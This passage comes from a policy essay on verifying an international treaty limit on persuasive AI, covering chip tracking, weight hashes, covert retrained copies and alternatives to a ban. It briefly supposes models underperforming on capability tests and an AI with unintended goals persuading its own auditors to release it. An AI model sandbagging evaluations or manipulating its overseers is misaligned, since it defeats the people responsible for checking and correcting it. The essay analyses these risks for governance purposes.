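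This works better for larger sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that fears AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The treaty would require each party to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

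Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what they were used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that software built into each chip copy the weights in its memory at random moments and store a fingerprint of them. The owner would keep a record of every large training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, check them for tampering, read the fingerprints and ask the owner which training run produced each one. The inspectors and the owner would then repeat parts of the training together to check that the record is genuine, with safeguards for the owner's data. Chip-producing countries would track sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

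Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors would have to check for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month. The figures below assume that the owner has 100,000 chips and that each stores a fingerprint every ten days on average.

| Operations in the training run | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 |
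| 1.3 × 10²⁶ (a hypothetical larger model) | 60 |

Large runs are much easier to detect because they use so many chips. Shavit estimates that a body about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had 280 active nuclear inspectors in 2021, could monitor the world for runs of 10²⁵ operations or more.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally each layer would be sufficient by itself. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and they worked independently, a violation would go undetected one time in 64. The layers that rely on people could start fairly soon, but states could probably circumvent those that rely on hardware until engineers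 make substantial progress.

A working system of this kind would give other states good reason to believe that nobody had used known chips to train a large model in secret. Inspectors would also learn which weights each run had produced and could test them for persuasiveness. But smaller models can be persuasive too. The small Llama system described earlier matched a version of GPT-4o, and a state that wants such a model can download one, so it has no reason to train one in secret.

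### Is it the same copy?

Inspectors can easily tell whether two copies of a model are identical by computing a hash of each copy's weights. A hash is a short string of characters that doesn't reveal the weights but in practice changes if even one of them does. If a hash computed on the day of the test matches one computed six months later in the data centre that serves the public, the weights are the same. Inspectors could also pick recorded conversations at random, rerun them on the tested weights and compare the replies, allowing for small differences between machines.

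Testing the public product from abroad is a weaker check, because a dishonest operator might recognise the testers. Baker and colleagues add that this kind of testing would miss anything the public never sees, such as a large AI disinformation farm.

Hashes have the same problem. A matching hash confirms that one machine holds the tested weights, but another machine may hold different ones. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for ideas in the IAEA's work checking that states do not divert nuclear technology to military use. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because uranium moved to a secret site is missing from the declared one, whereas a state that copies a model still has the original in place, with the right hash.

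### The most the model can do

As explained earlier, the 1,000-hour search in the model clause gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. A model may also underperform on a test, or its developer may cause it to.

Having two teams search separately would give the parties some idea of how much remains to be found. Further searching may add little if the teams' best setups score 12.8 and 13.1, but it would probably add more if they score 10 and 14. But both teams may have overlooked the same thing, especially if their members trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers.

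The research on verification helps little with this claim. Baker and colleagues treat the quality of the tests as a separate unsolved problem and concentrate on how one state could confirm that another had run a given test on the right model. Wasil and colleagues leave agreements about model testing to future work. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a brief on verification by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board does cover what capabilities a system demonstrates and whether its developer tested it properly.

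The score is easier to check. Another party with the same weights, setup and protocol can repeat the trial with its own volunteers, or ask its own statisticians to recalculate the result. The result will still have a margin of error, but the parties can agree beforehand how to treat it.

### An hour of extra training

A model may change after it passes the test. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty deals with later training by limiting computing power, measured in operations. They would rather limit what a trained system can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models with more than 10²³. Any run of more than 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no approval, and nobody would monitor them.

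Training for persuasion could easily be that small. Take a model with 70 billion weights, and suppose its owner trains it on 56,283 conversations, as many as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used for the model that picked Llama's replies. If each conversation contains 3,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), that makes about 170 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token:

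6 × 70 billion × 170 million ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ operations.

This is less than 1% of the amount at which monitoring would begin. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week. At that speed, the same chips would finish the persuasion training in about 75 minutes. Some methods need more computation, such as those in which the model writes and compares many practice replies, but even a run that used a hundred times as much would stay below the monitored level.

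Inspectors using Shavit's system would probably find nothing either. If each chip stored one fingerprint every ten days, 16 chips working for 75 minutes would store 0.08 fingerprints on average, with about a 92% chance of storing none. Storing fingerprints more often would slow down everyone's lawful work. Shavit acknowledges that the system does not apply to small-scale training and that further training of an existing model can cause serious harm.

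Scher and colleagues chose their limits to prevent superintelligence, which they expect to require far more computing power than persuasion, so their draft would miss persuasive systems. Lowering the limits would not help much, because a single H100 could do 7 × 10¹⁹ operations in about 20 hours. Inspectors would have to track individual chips and perhaps gaming computers. Shavit considers it highly unacceptable, on ethical grounds, to police what people do on their personal computers.

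In theory, there is a more direct solution. Baker and colleagues mention that a developer could encrypt every copy of a model's weights so that only chips with special security features could read them. A stolen or private copy would then be useless on ordinary chips. If the secure chips also recorded all their work, inspectors might be able to confirm that they knew about every use of the model. But the scheme would have to withstand attack by a state that owns the chips and may have made them, and engineers have not yet solved severe security problems with this approach. It also would not affect copies made before the encryption.

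### A private copy

A government could declare the 70-billion-weight model and have it pass the test at 12 points. An official could then copy the weights, which fit on a memory card, and give them to an intelligence agency that owns two AI servers with eight H100s each. After an afternoon of training, the copy might score 18 points, and the agency could use it to run thousands of fake accounts that discuss an election in another country.

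Inspectors who returned to the declared data centre would find nothing wrong, because the original model would still be there with the right hash. They would have to visit the agency to find the copy. The treaty could provide for challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a suspicious site at short notice. Wasil and colleagues point out that the body enforcing the chemical weapons ban can conduct them. But inspectors would need to know where to go, and few governments would willingly let foreigners search an intelligence agency's computers.

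Chip records would be of little use, because the agency's cluster is within the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft and would not have to be registered. Its two servers draw roughly 20 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite image or a country's electricity use.

The campaign itself would not need many more chips either. Holding a conversation takes about two operations per weight per token, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations for 3,000 tokens. Even at a tenth of their top speed, 16 H100s could hold about 650,000 such conversations a day. This is a rough estimate, but Baker and colleagues designed their layers to detect activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They expect that small-scale use could fall within the sensors' margins of error. Several layers would then fail for the same reason, so the earlier estimate that a cheat has one chance in 64 of going undetected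 would not apply.

Whistleblowers have a better chance, depending on how many people know. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting the violation in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

where n is the number of people who know. This comes to about 5% for 5 people, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500. Five engineers might be enough to retrain the copy. A foreign influence campaign probably takes more people, such as translators, account managers and the officials who choose the targets, though they may not know that the model is illegal.

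Rewards could make people more willing to report violations. Wasil and colleagues cite the $83 million that a US financial regulator awarded to three whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering asylum, which someone who informed on an intelligence agency would surely need.

The training data may be a better clue than the chips. Training a model on what changes people's minds usually requires collecting thousands of conversations and measuring opinions before and after each one. It would be difficult to limit knowledge of such a project to five people. But the state may already have suitable data from its own compliance tests, if its national institute keeps the transcripts.

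The target country may eventually notice the campaign. If investigators traced the accounts to the agency, they would have good evidence of foreign interference but weak evidence that anyone had broken the limit. The messages alone would not show how much they had changed people's minds. The declared model might have produced the same messages with a good prompt, and so might another country's model. Investigators could run the declared model with many prompts to see how often it writes anything similar. If it almost never did, they would have grounds for a challenge inspection, but by then the election might be over.

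### Weights that anyone can download

That case involves one government and one illegal copy, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can make such a copy. The model clause holds each state responsible for everyone under its jurisdiction. A student who retrained a downloaded model past 15 points would therefore put the country in breach, possibly without the student or the government ever finding out.

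Publishing the weights makes some checks easier. Any party can test an open model with its own volunteers and experts, without asking permission or entering a foreign data centre. But inspectors can no longer compare a single copy in use with the tested one, and nobody can prevent further training. The parties would have to rely on a test before release, and testers would have to predict what thousands of people might achieve over several years from what one team achieved in 1,000 hours. Because a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, it would be sensible to require a larger safety margin before publication, such as a maximum score of 10 points where a closed model is allowed 13.

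No such test is possible for the models that are already public. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They conclude that governments can't feasibly stop people from using the published models but can prevent large modifications to them. For persuasion, however, small modifications are the problem. The parties would therefore have to set the limit above whatever people can already achieve with published weights, or exempt those weights. Otherwise, nearly every country could be in breach on the day the treaty took effect.

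Open weights also make violations easier to deny. In the case of the intelligence agency, the government could claim that private citizens had downloaded and retrained a foreign model. If that were true, the state would still be in breach of the clause, but most people would judge it much less harshly.

### Access and secrets

For closed models, stronger checks usually require more access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections can often replace them. But inspections can also reveal a lot besides compliance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that an ideal scheme would show one side that the other is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets, and that a scheme might be acceptable for traffic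 statistics but impractical for state secrets.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the national security website War on the Rocks, that solving one of these problems can worsen another. Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. To check a run, inspectors might need to see how many chips a state has, how it connects them and what they are running. This could reveal how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Fearing this, the state restricts what inspectors see. The other side becomes less sure that the state is complying, and its politicians demand stricter checks, which would expose even more. Better software does not necessarily help, because a program that can find signs of a forbidden run in records may also be able to extract secrets from them, perhaps years later.

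This problem would be especially awkward for a persuasion limit. Testers have to look for the setup that makes a model most persuasive, so the better they do their job, the more they learn about how to build a system that breaks the treaty, whereas counting chips doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better model. Some of the testers may also work for a rival government.

Daley calls for "filterability", which means designing checks so the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else inspectors might learn. The inspected state should also be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. In a persuasion test, a joint team could work in a secure room and release only the score and its margin of error.

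The developer would presumably want a full log of the testers' work, to be sure that nobody had copied the weights. But the log would reveal the secret test issues. A neutral body could keep it sealed until after the verdict, and the testers would never use those issues again. That would protect the test, but the unsealed log would still show the developer how the testers had made the model more persuasive, and the developer could do the same to a private copy.

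Daley considers it conjecture whether filterability could work against a hostile state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. This seems plausible for comparing hashes or counting operations, but it is harder to see how any tool could keep the results of the search for the best setup secret, because the people searching will remember what they found.

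### Proof, detection and deterrence

No combination of these methods would prove that a state complies. Proof would require showing that all five claims are true of every system in the country, including any known only within a single office.

Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a large secret training run, a public product that differs from the tested version, or a score that another party can't reproduce. They would also probably hear of a violation that hundreds of employees knew about. But they would have only a small chance of finding a retrained copy of a model on 16 chips.

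Deterrence can work even when detection is unreliable. Shavit's system is meant for a cheat that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply, and a moderate risk of exposure might be enough to stop such a state. In the simplest terms, cheating is a bad bet if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance of getting caught, L is what the cheat would then lose and G is what it gains by cheating. If only five people know and the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss would have to be more than 20 times the gain. A company might well face a loss that large, because it could be shut out of its main markets for the sake of a slightly more persuasive chatbot. It also has many employees who might talk and a public product that inspectors can examine. It is hard to think of a penalty that would outweigh, by the same factor, what a government might gain from getting a friendly party elected next door.

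How much detection a treaty needs is a political decision, as Daley argues from the history of arms control. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only ones that required inspections. Governments negotiating a persuasion limit could make a similar bargain by limiting only the systems that companies offer to the public. They could check much of this agreement with hashes, repeated trials and visits to known data centres, but it would not cover a system that an intelligence agency runs on two servers.

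## Should crossing the threshold mean a ban?

Even a treaty that covered only the systems companies offer to the public would have to state what happens when one of them scores too high. Under the model clause, nobody may run it. OpenAI and Google chose something milder for themselves, since each may still release a model that crosses a threshold if it adds safeguards. A government that wants a ban has to defend five claims:

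1. Very persuasive AI could cause severe harm.
2. The harm would be hard to reverse.
3. It would come from the capability itself more than from how many people a system reaches or what its operator uses it for.
4. Other safeguards would not be enough.
5. A ban would cost less than the harm it prevents.

### Severe harm

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it argued that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need answers "at a systemic or societal level", in a passage that thezvi quotes. The governance framework that OpenAI published a year later gives as examples of severe harm more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI doesn't confine severe harm to those examples, and it now lists manipulation as a systemic risk. But a test built around deaths and damage suits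 weapons and hacking much better than politics, because a manipulated election may cause neither.

Harm to individuals is easier to document. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Character.ai, which makes companion chatbots, face more than a dozen lawsuits over serious and even deadly harms, some of them to children. It describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after many hours talking with an AI companion. In such a case, the danger seems to come from a vulnerable person's attachment to a chatbot rather than from any unusual skill in argument. A chatbot that barely moved strangers' views on tax policy could do the same damage. These cases are a strong reason to regulate companion chatbots, but they do little to support a limit on average persuasive effect.

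The political harm is more speculative. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. The richest corporations, campaigns and governments could replace their human persuaders with better AI ones. Or the companies that build the systems could gain leverage by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. But AI's persuasive skill has been demonstrated. Among people who initially opposed the position they were assigned, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

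Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that an AI system with goals its developers never intended might persuade the people who audit it. It would have to convince only a few auditors, rather than the public, and they might then release something dangerous.

Severe harm is plausible, though nobody has yet traced a political catastrophe to a persuasive chatbot. A plausible risk would justify precautions, but a ban needs more support.

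### Could people undo it?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks the company tracks most closely: they should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks only the last criterion could explain why OpenAI left persuasion out. He partly accepts this reasoning, because a company has less need to prepare for a harm that people can deal with after it starts. Google also counts on the harm being slow and on social defences, but it still tracks persuasion.

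The experiments partly support the sceptics, since most of the effect of these conversations fades within a year. But the effects of what people do while they are persuaded can last much longer. Money sent to a fraudster is gone even if the victim changes his mind the next morning. A government that wins narrowly stays in office after its voters change their minds, and if it rewrites the election law, the next election may not remove it.

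Mowshowitz's main objection is that people might not want to undo the harm, because the AI would have talked them out of seeing it as harm. A system at OpenAI's old critical level, which could get almost anyone to act against their own interest, could presumably also convince them that it was not at that level. Social defences would then fail, because they depend on people noticing that something is wrong. This seems right for a system that persuades nearly everyone, but current systems do not. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the people who initially opposed the AI's position still did not support it afterwards, and people like them would go on objecting.

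A small group of auditors is more vulnerable to persuasion. Suppose a board of five votes on whether a system is safe to release, and the system has a 48% chance of winning over each member, independently of the others. It would win a majority about 46% of the time. If any one member could block the release, the system would have to win over all five, which would happen about 2.5% of the time. The real numbers would differ, since auditors are not survey volunteers and an argument that convinces one expert will often convince the next. But changing the voting rule, or keeping the system from talking to the board at all, is far less drastic than a ban.

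### Capability, reach or use

People have to talk to a chatbot before it can persuade them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting people's attention is harder. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness, because pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person.

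Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure both steps. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, compared with an unrelated video, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. The researchers then used advertisements on Meta's platforms to offer people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, 73 had a conversation in which they sent at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, the result would be

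130,000,000 × (73 ÷ 8,253) × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 extra votes.

That could decide a close election, but it is small relative to 130 million people. Reach has much more room to grow than persuasiveness. A more persuasive chatbot could at most raise the 5 points to 100, a twentyfold increase. The share of people who respond is under 1%, so it could in principle rise more than a hundredfold.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an extra vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional video advertising. As they partly acknowledge, this comparison depends heavily on an assumption. They assumed that a chatbot keeps all of its experimental effect in real life, while an advertisement keeps only 1%, the lowest guess among 12 experts they surveyed. With the median guess of 14%, an extra vote would cost about $7 with advertising, far less than with a chatbot.

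These figures apply to campaigns that have to find an audience. A company with a popular chatbot already has one and would not need advertisements, so Simon's bottleneck hardly affects it. It would not need an exceptionally persuasive system either, as the earlier example of a weak system with 300 million users showed. Capability matters most clearly in the case of auditors, because they usually have to read what a system writes in order to examine it.

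AI-assisted fraud depends mostly on how people use a system. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who approached victims through text messages, fake job offers and social media advertisements. They used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. Any ordinary chatbot can write fluent English, and no realistic limit on persuasion would remove that ability.

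The claim that harm comes mainly from capability is therefore the weakest of the five. It seems wrong for most scams and mass campaigns, and a treaty on persuasion would be an odd way to protect a few auditors.

### Would other safeguards be enough?

OpenAI said in 2025 that it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes several critics. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, considered the change a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not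 to be named, thought the change reasonable, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a less clear-cut risk than helping someone attack with a biological weapon.

Bogen's worry is a good argument for binding rules, because a company can't rewrite a treaty when its model gets close to the threshold. But binding rules could require safeguards instead of banning the system.

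One safeguard OpenAI pointed to is its work on provenance, which means recording where content came from. This may help with a fake photograph, but knowing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't seem to protect people from its arguments. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do is more promising. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that information about a chatbot's persuasive intent and instructions reduced its persuasive effect but did not eliminate it. The paper suggests that the EU's regulation on political advertising would be a better model than rules about whether content is authentic. It also suggests that people who dislike being persuaded by AI might think less of the cause it promotes, which would make campaigns more reluctant to use it.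 Regulators could combine these disclosures with the slower replies and accuracy requirements discussed earlier.

An intelligence agency would remove these safeguards, but it would also ignore a ban, and would probably get away with it. The strongest argument for a ban over mandatory safeguards is that it would prevent theft and later misuse. If a law-abiding company never builds an extremely persuasive model, nobody can steal it, and the company's next owner can't use it against the public. This advantage is smaller if others can get similar results by retraining a model they have downloaded.

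### What people would lose

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories and that the effect lasted two months. Chen and colleagues cite a later study in which this worked even when the researchers presented the chatbot as a human expert. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, a chatbot also lowered belief by about 12 points. Simon mentions helping people quit smoking as another possible use. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. It might also leave citizens better informed, but only if the AI is more accurate than whatever it replaces and people can absorb so many claims at once.

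A ban would also affect free expression, since it would forbid a tool for being too persuasive. Governments already influence what chatbots will argue. Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) describes a study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta set up. The Board asked ten commercial models for material such as critical pamphlets and reasons to join a protest. For a user in Australia, the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in Japan, Britain or the United States than those in China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand. Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles, but not against the Thai king. The Board could not determine what caused these differences.

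A persuasion limit could make this worse. A developer close to the limit might train its model to avoid political argument, starting with the subjects that governments complain about most. Testers who undid the refusals would find that the model could still persuade, so the developer would have to make it worse at arguing in general. Users would then get less help writing to their member of parliament or appealing an insurance company's decision.

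Radsch raises a competing right, freedom of thought. She argues that people have no enforceable right to it, and that a few corporations are building systems that shape perception, preference and emotion. This is a serious objection to flattery and hidden influence, but a weaker one to open arguments that the listener can examine and reject. It therefore supports rules about methods better than a limit on how persuasive a system may be.

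Whether the costs are worth paying depends on how much harm the ban would really prevent. Suppose the systems above the limit would otherwise cause 100 units of harm, 80 through covert government operations and 20 through companies. If the ban prevented 10% of the first and 90% of the second, it would prevent

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 units.

The ban would be worthwhile only if everyone else lost less than 26 from it, even though the danger that motivated it was 100. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely because the operators with the worst intentions are also the hardest to inspect.

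Whether a ban makes sense also depends on how high the limit is set. A ban at expert level would remove models that people use every day. A ban on systems that can get almost anyone to act against their own interest could prevent enormous harm and would take away very little of value, since it is hard to think of an honest use that needs such a system. The case for a ban therefore gets stronger as the limit rises, but testing gets harder because research ethics restricts which experiments can be run.

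### Three tests for a red line

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a group of experts including the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a red line should ideally have three properties. Clarity means that the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that violations cause severe harm and clearly breach social norms. Universality means that the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times.

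The 15-point limit in the model clause does fairly well on clarity, but only because it defines persuasion as whatever happens in one short typed conversation. It does badly on obvious unacceptability, because few people would be appalled by a 16-point system that raised money for sick children, or see a moral difference between 14 points and 16. The limit also lacks universality, because a system's effect varies between audiences and can change over the years for the same audience.

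Norms also vary between countries. *What to Know About China's First AI Companion Rules* (Feng, 2026) describes Chinese limits on AI companions that expose a gap in American regulation. Some governments would want the treaty to forbid a chatbot that persuaded citizens to join a protest, while others would call this free speech.

A ban on covertly manipulating another country's voters does better. Most people would find such manipulation unacceptable, and governments accused of it usually deny it, which suggests they accept the norm, at least in public. The ban is only moderately clear, since someone has to decide what counts as manipulation.

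Falling short on one test does not necessarily rule out a ban, and the Forum's group admits that some of its own examples fall short. Its line against advising on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. People still support that line because the outcome is so plainly terrible. By contrast, testers could define the 15-point limit precisely but would struggle to explain why crossing it is an outrage.

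### Ban, trigger or purpose rule

The parties could attach a consequence other than a ban to the same measurement. For a 15-point threshold and a test in a single country, the earlier calculation put the pass mark at 8.9 points if that country has to stand for all the others. A system with a true average effect of 10 points, well below the threshold, would score above that mark and fail almost two times in three. Under a ban, nobody could use it. If failing the test triggered safeguards instead, people could keep using the system, but the developer would have to report the score, tell users when the chatbot is trying to persuade them and guard the weights more carefully.

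A trigger can use a cautious rule because a false alarm does much less harm than it would under a ban. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A treaty could adapt Google's procedure, which includes the alert thresholds and safeguards described earlier and also requires a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use) before the company releases a model that has reached the critical level. An outside body would have to judge the safety case. Otherwise the trigger would have the weakness that Mowshowitz sees in OpenAI's rules, which let the company release a high-risk model once it decides that its own safeguards are sufficient.

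Cheating also does less damage under a trigger than under a ban. A state that obeys a ban gives up systems that its rival may secretly keep, so each has reason to suspect the other and to cheat first. Under a trigger, the state keeps its systems, and its citizens still benefit from the safeguards even if a rival hides a result. But Google warns that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless all developers adopt them.

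The third form would prohibit a purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does. Its general purpose criterion treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A waterworks may store chlorine to purify water, but an army may not load it into shells. The rule covers new poisons too, so the drafters did not have to foresee every one.

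For persuasion, such a rule might prohibit any AI system built or run to manipulate the public covertly, and permit teaching, health advice and open campaigning. The requirement about types and quantities would roughly correspond to a requirement that a system's accounts and data fit a permitted purpose. A health ministry's chatbot, for example, does not need 10,000 fake accounts or a list of wavering voters in another country. Investigators could treat either as evidence of a prohibited purpose without measuring how persuasive the system is, so measurement error would not matter.

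But enforcing the rule would require proving intent, usually after the campaign had begun. The rule would also miss harm that nobody intends. A companion chatbot could slowly make its users more extreme, or a system could mislead its own auditors, without the developer having any forbidden purpose.

| | Ban above the threshold | Trigger | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a false alarm | People lose a lawful system | Extra reports and safeguards | An innocent operator faces an investigation |
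| Measurement error it can bear | Little | A good deal | Any amount, since it needs no score |
| Result of undetected cheating | The cheat gains an advantage over states that comply | The cheat's users lose protection | A covert campaign continues |
| Missing verification it can bear | Very little | Some, if most developers comply | Some, if investigators can expose campaigns afterwards |
| Main gap | Weak systems with a huge audience | Operators who remove the safeguards | Harm that nobody intends |

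The purpose rule and the trigger would work well together. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose rule with lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, and it limits each state to one tonne of the most dangerous group. A persuasion treaty could likewise prohibit covert manipulation with any system, however weak, and use test scores to decide which systems developers must declare and protect.

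The evidence supports that combination better than a ban at 15 or 20 points. A ban would be easier to justify for systems that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, if testers found a safe way to recognise them. Until then, a developer could be required to pause the release of a system that scored very high while an outside body examined it. Governments would then have time to decide without committing to a ban in advance.
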